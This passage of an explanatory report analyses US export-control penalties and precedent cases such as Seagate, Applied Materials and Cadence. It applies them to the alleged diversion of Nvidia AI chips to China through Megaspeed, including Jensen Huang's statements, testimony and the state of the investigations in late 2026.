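The maximum civil fine for each violation is a fixed sum or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Congress set the fixed sum at $300,000, and inflation adjustments had raised it to $374,474 by January 2025, according to BIS's *Penalties*. The fixed sum did not change in 2026. Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026* explains that a government shutdown had prevented officials from publishing the price data needed for the annual adjustment.

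The fixed sum matters only for transactions worth less than about $187,000. At $34,000 a chip, one eight-chip server costs about $272,000, so even a single server is above that level. For the $100 million sale:

maximum civil fine = 2 × $100 million = $200 million

If the seller had split the order into ten shipments of $10 million, the maximum penalty for each would be $20 million and the total would be the same.

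BIS rarely starts from the maximum penalty. Under its settlement guidance, the starting point depends on whether the seller reported its own violation and whether the case is "egregious", which BIS judges mainly by wilfulness, awareness and harm. The table applies the guidance to the $100 million sale.

| | Ordinary case | Egregious case |
|---|---|---|
| Seller reported it | Up to $50 million | Up to $100 million |
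| BIS found out another way | Up to $100 million | Up to $200 million |

BIS can then lower the figure for a good compliance program, cooperation, or evidence that it would probably have granted a licence, or raise it for a deliberate decision not to report a significant violation. For careless mistakes with no aggravating factors, BIS often takes no action or sends a warning letter.

A criminal conviction under ECRA carries a fine of up to $1 million per violation and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. The court must also order a convicted company to forfeit the gross proceeds of the violation, which in this example could be the full $100 million. Another federal statute allows a fine of up to twice the gross gain from a crime, which can far exceed ECRA's $1 million.

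The government can also take away a company's right to export, for up to ten years after certain criminal convictions. During that time, other businesses may not take part in the company's exports. A full ban would probably hurt Nvidia more than any of these fines, because its chips come from Taiwan and most of its large customers operate in many countries. But a full ban is unlikely because so many American companies depend on those chips.

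David Peters, BIS's head of enforcement, has called the current maximum fines insufficient, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement*. A maximum fine of twice the transaction's value may not deter sellers, because many violations go undetected. If a seller expects to make $60 million from an unlawful $100 million sale, a $200 million fine removes the expected profit only if the chance of having to pay it is at least 30 percent.

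### What earlier sellers knew and paid

The largest penalty BIS has imposed by itself was $300 million, against the disk-drive maker Seagate in 2023. According to BIS's *BIS Imposes $300 Million Penalty Against Seagate Technology LLC* (2023), Seagate supplied about 7.4 million drives, worth $1.1 billion, to Huawei or in deals involving it, without the licences it needed. Huawei, a Chinese telecommunications company, was on the Entity List. After its only two competitors announced that they were stopping, Seagate openly continued, signing an agreement as Huawei's "strategic supplier" and extending the company more than $1 billion in credit. Nobody disputed who the customer was, and the legal question was whether the rules covered drives that Seagate made abroad.

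Seagate paid about 27 percent of the value of the drives, though BIS estimated that this was more than twice its net profit on them. Applied Materials, which makes equipment for chip factories, sent machines worth about $126 million to South Korea for assembly and then on to SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker on the Entity List. In February 2026 it agreed to pay about $252 million, or 200 percent of the machines' value, which BIS described as the maximum allowed by law. Tom's Hardware's *Applied Materials to pay $252 million BIS penalty* reports that the company kept shipping after BIS had written to it about SMIC. Applied Materials (2026) said it had misunderstood how the regulations applied. The Justice Department closed its own investigation without taking action, as TrendForce reported, so a company can pay the civil maximum without facing criminal charges.

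Of these cases, the one against Cadence, which makes chip design tools, is the closest to the accusations against Nvidia because it involved a customer using another name. The Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million* describes at least 59 exports to CSCC, an alias for China's National University of Defense Technology, which had been on the Entity List since 2015. Employees of Cadence's Chinese subsidiary knew who the customer was. They installed equipment on the university's campus, and the head of sales in China told colleagues to write the university's name only in Chinese characters because the subject was "too sensitive". They also hid the facts from Cadence's compliance staff.

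Cadence agreed in July 2025 to plead guilty to conspiracy. Its criminal penalties were nearly $118 million and its civil penalties more than $95 million, but each agency credited some of what Cadence paid the other. According to Duffy, Lenzner and colleagues in *DOJ and BIS Flex Enforcement Priorities*, the misconduct involved only a few people at an indirectly owned subsidiary. Nvidia therefore could not rely on its compliance staff's ignorance if people in sales had known that Megaspeed was a front.

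Seagate and Applied Materials each knew the name of a customer on the Entity List, and Cadence's employees knew the real name behind a customer's alias. There is no public evidence of that kind about Nvidia. Megaspeed was not on the Entity List when Nvidia supplied it, and nobody has published a message in which an Nvidia employee said who was really behind Megaspeed or that its servers were going to China.

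All three cases settled, so no judge decided how much knowledge was enough for a breach. The settlements show only what BIS and prosecutors could persuade companies to accept. A company that fights and loses can expect to pay more, because BIS says penalties are usually higher once litigation has begun.

### "No evidence of any AI chip diversion"

Huang made this remark to Bloomberg News in Taipei on May 17, 2025 (Droulers, 2025, *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China*). His reasons were that a Grace Blackwell system, one of Nvidia's largest products, weighs nearly two tons, so nobody could carry it in a backpack, and that customers monitored themselves very carefully because they wanted to keep buying.

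Neither reason is very good. Smugglers can use lorries and cargo planes, and an eight-chip H100 server weighs only about 130 kilograms. Customers also have no reason to report themselves. Singapore's investigation was already public when Huang spoke, and BIS had published its list of red flags for AI chips four days earlier because it was worried about diversion. Huang's claim that there was "no evidence" was therefore too strong, though he could reasonably have said that nobody had proved diversion or that he had seen no evidence of it.

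An overconfident remark does not prove that Huang knew his chips were going to China, because it could equally suggest that he had not asked his staff. But BIS asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed in the same month as the remark. If the request had arrived before he spoke and Huang had been told about it, he knew that US investigators suspected at least one customer and had good reason to speak less confidently.

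ECRA prohibits false or misleading statements to officials in an export investigation or a licence application, but it does not prohibit false statements to journalists. At the Senate hearing, Elizabeth Warren asked whether Nvidia had accurately described the risk of Chinese military access to its chips when it applied for export licences. According to Mollman, Huang replied that the company had argued China's military was unlikely to depend on American technology.

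That was a prediction, which is hard to prove false. But an applicant has a continuing duty to tell the Commerce Department if a material fact changes. It arises when new information would alert "a reasonably prudent person", a lower threshold than awareness of a high probability. If Nvidia told BIS as a fact that a particular military organisation did not use its chips, and later saw good evidence that it did, it may have had to correct the record. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Huang told the House that he was not aware of the Chinese military using them, so investigators would need to find out what the staff who prepared the applications knew.

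### Belief and knowledge

Huang chose his words more carefully in his December 2026 Senate statement. Its key sentence denied only that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to customers it "believed" were diverting them or would divert them. That could be true even if the company had knowledge under the EAR. The table applies both standards, belief and EAR knowledge, to the employee responsible for a sale.

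| What the employee thought about diversion | Belief? | Knowledge under the EAR? |
|---|---|---|
| It was certain | Yes | Yes |
| It was very likely, but he hoped for the best | Arguably not | Yes |
| It was possible but unlikely | No | No |
| He never considered it | No | No |

The second row matters most. People can be aware of a serious risk without admitting to themselves that they believe the worst. BIS only has to show that the employee was aware of how likely the worst was, not that he had reached a conclusion.

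Huang's statement also covers only customers to which Nvidia sold chips. Most of Megaspeed's servers came from Aivres, a server maker, so Aivres was Nvidia's customer for those sales. Nvidia could have had no doubts about Aivres and still known that Megaspeed would divert the chips. The statement also leaves out Chinese-owned buyers outside China, which needed a licence even if the chips never moved. It still denies the most serious accusation, that Nvidia sold chips directly to a company it thought was smuggling them.

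Mast based his charge of "willful blindness" largely on Huang's failure to answer basic questions about Megaspeed under oath. That failure is surprising because Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had known for weeks that he would be questioned. But his poor memory in December 2026 is weak evidence of what he was trying to avoid in 2024. Under the Supreme Court's test, Mast would need evidence from the time of the sales, such as an order not to investigate Megaspeed or a refusal to read a report about it.

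The transcript contains some leads. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026) highlights passages in which Huang said he routinely deleted his messages and had discussed Megaspeed with Teter but did not recall the details. He also testified that he had been in "sporadic" contact with Alice Huang since late 2023, around the time Nvidia approved Megaspeed. Many people routinely delete messages, and doing so before an investigation begins need not be suspicious, but deleting them to keep them from investigators would be much more serious. Either way, some of the best evidence of what he knew may now exist only on other people's phones.

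### What the government told Nvidia

Nvidia has stressed that the government never formally told it to stop selling to Megaspeed. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a spokesperson said Nvidia had blocked the company voluntarily, although Megaspeed was neither on the Entity List nor the subject of an "is informed" letter. BIS uses such letters to tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular customer, use or product. Applied Materials received one about SMIC, and Nvidia a similar one about its H20 chip.

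Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, has told Commerce to preserve its records on Nvidia and Megaspeed and asked for a list of all "is informed" letters since January 1, 2025. The list would help test Nvidia's account, but it would leave out letters from the last months of 2024, when BIS had already visited Megaspeed's data centre. It would also leave out informal warnings, such as the one US officials reportedly gave Nvidia after that visit.

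Meeks has asked why the administration did not tell Nvidia about its national security concerns. He may mean that the Trump administration failed to follow up on those earlier warnings. Investigators often keep quiet so that a suspect doesn't destroy evidence, but if Megaspeed was smuggling, Commerce's silence allowed it to keep buying. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has blamed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for not blacklisting Megaspeed sooner.

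The lack of a formal letter helps Nvidia because prosecutors cannot say that the company ignored a written instruction about this customer, as BIS could about Applied Materials. But the ordinary rules apply even without a letter. The May 2025 request for records was also a strong hint that something was wrong, so even if Nvidia's staff had heard nothing before, they then had reason to look closely at any further order for Megaspeed.

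Huang told the Senate that he had never received a defensive intelligence briefing about Alice Huang either. In these briefings, US officials warn someone that a foreign intelligence service may be targeting them. A briefing might have ended the relationship sooner, but the lack of one does not establish what Nvidia knew about Megaspeed's servers.

In August 2025, Teter emailed the BIS agents investigating Megaspeed to say that Kessler had given Nvidia permission to contact them. The agents refused to meet him and forwarded the emails to Kessler, who told them to follow the rules strictly. Some officials thought the contact could taint the investigation, and the Justice Department then asked Commerce to pause its work. This account comes from the *New York Times*, as summarised by Stanciuc (2026) in *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*.

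The order of events alone does not show that Teter's email caused the pause, though the headline suggests it did. The Commerce and Justice Departments say that Justice took the lead after BIS agents visited Megaspeed in June. Prosecutors often take over when an investigation looks likely to become a criminal case. Teter agrees that Kessler sent him to the enforcement officials. Asking them about the case was not itself an export violation, but it proves that Nvidia's general counsel knew of the investigation by August. If Nvidia later supplied chips that it knew were for Megaspeed, it could not claim that Megaspeed had seemed like any other customer.

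Official support is also a weak defence. On November 23, Trump relayed in a social media post the attorney general's assurance that officials had no evidence against Huang. The assurance did not cover Nvidia or any evidence that might emerge later. Geraghty objected that it was less definitive than Trump suggested, and cited officials who said that chips had reached China. That means somebody probably broke the law, but it does not show that Huang did.

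BIS can reopen a case when it learns more, even after formally deciding to take no action. A social media post offers less protection than such a decision. Courts recognise a narrow defence for people who reasonably relied on an authorised official's assurance that their conduct was legal. Nvidia might use this defence for rentals to Chinese companies, which BIS had said for years were outside its rules. Nvidia could not have relied on Trump's post, because it came more than a year after the company stopped selling to Megaspeed, and official silence is not an assurance.

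### Where the investigations stand

The Justice Department leads the criminal investigation of Megaspeed. In their joint statement of November 17, 2026, Justice and Commerce promised to use the full extent of the law against Megaspeed for any crimes it may have committed. They did not describe Nvidia as a suspect. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* found no public charges or court filings in the case as of December 1.

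| Investigator | Subject | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department, with BIS | Possible crimes by Megaspeed | Open, with no public charges |
| FBI | A matter involving Jensen Huang | Trump said in November that the FBI was looking into it; the FBI has not confirmed this |
| House committees | Nvidia, Megaspeed and national security | Have questioned Huang and Teter |
| Senate Banking Committee | Nvidia's compliance and Commerce's conduct | Has questioned Huang; Lutnick is due on December 17 |
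| Nvidia's board | Huang's relationship with Alice Huang | Open |
| Singapore | Alice Huang and Megaspeed | No announced result |
| Malaysia | Whether Speedmatrix sent chips abroad | No announced result |

The committees can publish evidence and refer it to prosecutors, but they cannot charge or fine anyone. Nvidia's board can dismiss Huang, and it could report any violations its lawyers find to BIS. If Nvidia reported them before BIS learned of them from another source, the starting point for the fine could fall by half.

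If the Justice Department decided not to prosecute, BIS could still bring a civil case. BIS would then have to decide which sales Nvidia itself had made and when, and whether the rule in force at the time required knowledge.
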